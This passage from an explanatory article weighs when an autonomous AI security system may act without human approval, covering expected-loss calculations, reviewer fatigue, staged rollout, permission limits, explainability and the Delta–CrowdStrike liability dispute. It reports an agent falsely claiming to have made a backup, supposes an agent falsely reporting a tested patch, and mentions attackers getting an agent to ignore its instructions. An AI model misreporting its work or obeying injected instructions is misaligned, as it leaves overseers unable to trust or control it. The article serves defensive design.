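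Suppose review takes a week, a breach would cost $5 million, and an outage would cost $500,000. Review would cut the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%. Skipping review would add an expected loss of $7,500, which is 1.5% of $500,000.

If the week's delay carries a 0.1% chance of a breach, the expected loss from waiting is $5,000, and the company should wait. At 1%, the expected loss is $50,000, and the system should act. The break-even point is 0.15%. Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, so the risk of delaying most fixes would probably be below that. The risk could easily be higher if attackers are already using the flaw and can reach the affected server.

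The length of the review matters as much as whether there is one. If the 1% risk is spread evenly over the week, a one-day review costs about $7,100 in expected breach losses, slightly less than the $7,500 it saves. A one-hour review costs about $300. So even in the more dangerous case, the company should keep the reviewer if it can get an answer within a day. Kai's argument for removing approval is strongest for companies where review takes longer than a day.

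The same rule can justify isolating machines that are probably healthy. Suppose that only 5% of alarms are real, and that waiting an hour to respond to a real one adds a 10% chance of the $5 million breach. The expected loss from waiting is then 5% × 10% × $5 million, or $25,000. Wrongly isolating a laptop for that hour might cost $500 in lost work. Since 95% of alarms are false, the expected loss from isolating it is $475. For the booking server, the cost might be $50,000 and the expected loss $47,500. The system should therefore isolate the laptop by itself but ask a person about the server.

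Estimating the probabilities is the hard part. Nathan Smolenski, the CISO of Qualys, recommends measuring how long an exploitable flaw stays open in a company's own systems, instead of counting from the day the flaw became public (interview in Zorz, 2026, *Qualys CISO on what security teams can do as exploit campaigns grow*). This would help estimate *p*. A company can estimate *u* and *r* from its past changes if it recorded which ones caused outages and who reviewed them.

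The expected loss is also the same for a 1% chance of losing $5 million as for a certain loss of $50,000. A small company that couldn't survive a $5 million breach should give that risk more weight. A hospital may need to give an outage more weight too, since a dollar figure doesn't measure the harm to patients.

### Approval can do harm too

The calculation above assumes that the reviewer catches three-quarters of the bad fixes, which is optimistic for someone with a long queue. A person with 400 requests to approve in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Suppose this reviewer catches only one bad fix in ten, cutting the chance of an outage from 2% to 1.8%. Review then saves only $1,000 per fix, while a week's wait costs at least $5,000 even in the safer case, so the company would be better off without a reviewer.

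Amit Shah, the head of InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". That person can't predict what the patch will break, however much time there is. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can use the known flaws. Bank of America has 3,000 employees patching flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model and has hired 1,000 contractors to help, which few companies could do.

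Human decision-making also did not prevent the best-documented failures. Cloudflare's engineers chose to switch off the testing tool and followed an established procedure. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the rule that crashed 8.5 million machines. Both outages were so large because a change reached too many machines at once, and approval from another person with the same information would probably not have prevented them.

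Steinhauer compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. On this view, a company whose patches never cause an outage may be patching too slowly. But David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, warned Walker that organizations are cutting cross-checks, tests and safeguards to work faster and more cheaply. Both can be right, since a company can remove an approval step that catches nothing and keep the tests that work.

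A company can test its reviewers by slipping fixes it knows are bad into the approval queue and counting how many they reject, as Microsoft's phishing study did with falsely labeled emails. If the reviewers approve nearly all of the bad fixes, the company should give them fewer requests and more information, or stop counting approval as a safeguard.

People can also approve a type of action in advance. For example, a company might let the system update browsers on office laptops at any time but require it to ask before changing anything that handles payments. This leaves reviewers more time for the payment changes. Smolenski recommends a similar approach he calls asset tiering, which means sorting machines by importance and treating each group differently.

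### Which safeguards fit which failures?

Each type of failure needs somewhat different protection.

| Failure | Main safeguards | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fix breaks a service | Staged deployment, automatic rollback | A fault appears only after the last stage, or the fix has already changed stored data |
| A false alarm locks people out | Reversible actions, a quick way to regain access | The business loses work in the meantime |
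| An attacker provokes the system | A limit on how many actions it may take in an hour | The attacker uses up the limit with decoys |
| An agent exceeds its task | Narrow permissions that the agent can't change | The agent makes a mistake with a permitted action |

A company starting to automate should begin with actions it can easily reverse, such as suspending an account. It can later add fixes that the system can release in stages and roll back. Deleting data or changing how a database stores its records should come last, if at all, because a rollback doesn't undo either.

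Staged deployment can change the result of the decision rule. Suppose the system sends each fix to 5% of the machines first, and 80% of bad fixes fail visibly there. Each of those failures costs $25,000 instead of $500,000. The average cost of an outage drops to $120,000, and the extra expected loss from skipping review drops from $7,500 to $1,800. The system should now act without approval in both of the original cases, even when the week's risk of a breach is only 0.1%. If CrowdStrike had sent its rule to 1% of the affected machines first, at most 85,000 would have crashed, early enough for the company to stop the rollout.

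Safeguards can fail too, often because they don't cover every case. Cloudflare had a gradual release system, but the second change didn't go through it. Its emergency off switch had worked many times, but nobody had tried it on that type of rule, and using it triggered the outage. CrowdStrike had software that checked new rules before release, but it relied on the same assumption as the faulty rule, that Falcon supplied 21 items, so the rule passed.

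A company also has to decide what happens when the defense breaks. After its outage, Cloudflare planned to make more of its systems "fail open", so that if a settings file was faulty, traffic would pass through without a security score instead of being blocked. That keeps websites running, but gives attackers an opening if they can cause the fault. A news site might prefer to fail open, while a bank might prefer to block transfers until someone fixes the problem.

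Software outside the model should enforce the limits on permissions. Telling an agent in its instructions not to touch the booking system isn't enough, because the agent may misinterpret the instructions or an attacker may get it to ignore them. If the agent's account has no access to the booking system, the agent can't change anything there in either case. Software outside the model should also limit the number of actions. If a system can lock only 20 accounts an hour without a person's help, it can't lock out all 2,000 employees overnight on its own.

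### Can a model explain why it acted?

Many of the CISOs Kai surveyed said auditability and explainability would make them more confident in automated fixes. The survey combined the two in one answer, but a record of what a system did is much easier to trust than a model's explanation of why it did it.

When a defense system follows fixed rules, its records can show exactly why it acted. If a rule isolates any machine that contacts a known criminal server, the rule's name and the time of the contact fully explain the action. A language model's decisions don't come from such rules, and it generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. The explanation can therefore be clear and plausible without matching the process that led to the action.

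The JADEPUFFER agent claimed, without evidence, to have made a backup. A defense agent could just as easily write that it had tested a patch when it hadn't, so its claims shouldn't be taken at face value. Separate software should record the agent's commands, the data it saw, the permissions it used and the results, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit that record.

A company can also test an explanation. Suppose an agent isolates a server and gives 40 failed logins as its reason. Staff can rerun the case in a copy of the system with the failed logins removed. The logins weren't necessary for the decision if the agent still isolates the server, but they probably mattered if it no longer does. Because a model's answers vary, staff would have to run both versions many times. This is too slow for every action, but reasonable for a sample or after a serious mistake.

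An explanation that doesn't reveal the model's real reasons can still help a reviewer if it contains claims the reviewer can check. For example, "The server sent 4 gigabytes to an unknown address at 2:10 a.m." is useful even if the model based its decision on something else. According to Zorz, Smolenski wants automated fixes to come with reproducible evidence before anyone accepts them. Reproducible evidence is a better standard than a convincing explanation, which may only make a tired reviewer agree faster.

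### Who answers for the damage?

Courts have not yet settled who pays when an automatic security update causes an outage. Delta Air Lines canceled 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike outage and said it lost $500 million. A lawyer for CrowdStrike replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

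Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed much of the case to continue, including a gross negligence claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Software contracts usually limit what the seller has to pay, but courts are often unwilling to apply such a limit to gross negligence, which is carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake. The judge dismissed a fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

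The dispute over permission is the most relevant to autonomous defense. CrowdStrike argues that its contract authorized it to access and update Delta's systems, ch-aviation reports. The judge nevertheless let Delta pursue a claim of unauthorized access, partly because Delta alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates. The ruling didn't decide whether that allegation is true. In a filing available in June 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence.

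The company that uses the software still has to answer to its customers and regulators. US authorities investigated Delta over the 2024 disruption and closed the case in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. Insurers may not pay quickly either. United Airlines' cyber insurer has told a court that it owes nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

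None of these disputes concerns a decision by an AI agent. If a customer turns on automatic fixes and the agent chooses a bad one, the vendor can blame the customer's settings, and the customer can blame the vendor's model. The option to delay CrowdStrike's updates could also shift some blame to customers, since those who choose immediate delivery have accepted some of the risk.

A CISO can settle part of this before switching the system on. The contract can list the actions the system may take alone, state who pays for a wrong one and up to what amount, and give the customer access to the full record. Participants in the Cloud Security Alliance meetings also discussed contract terms for changes to the model. These matter because a company may spend months testing an agent before trusting it to act, and the vendor can then replace the model behind it overnight.
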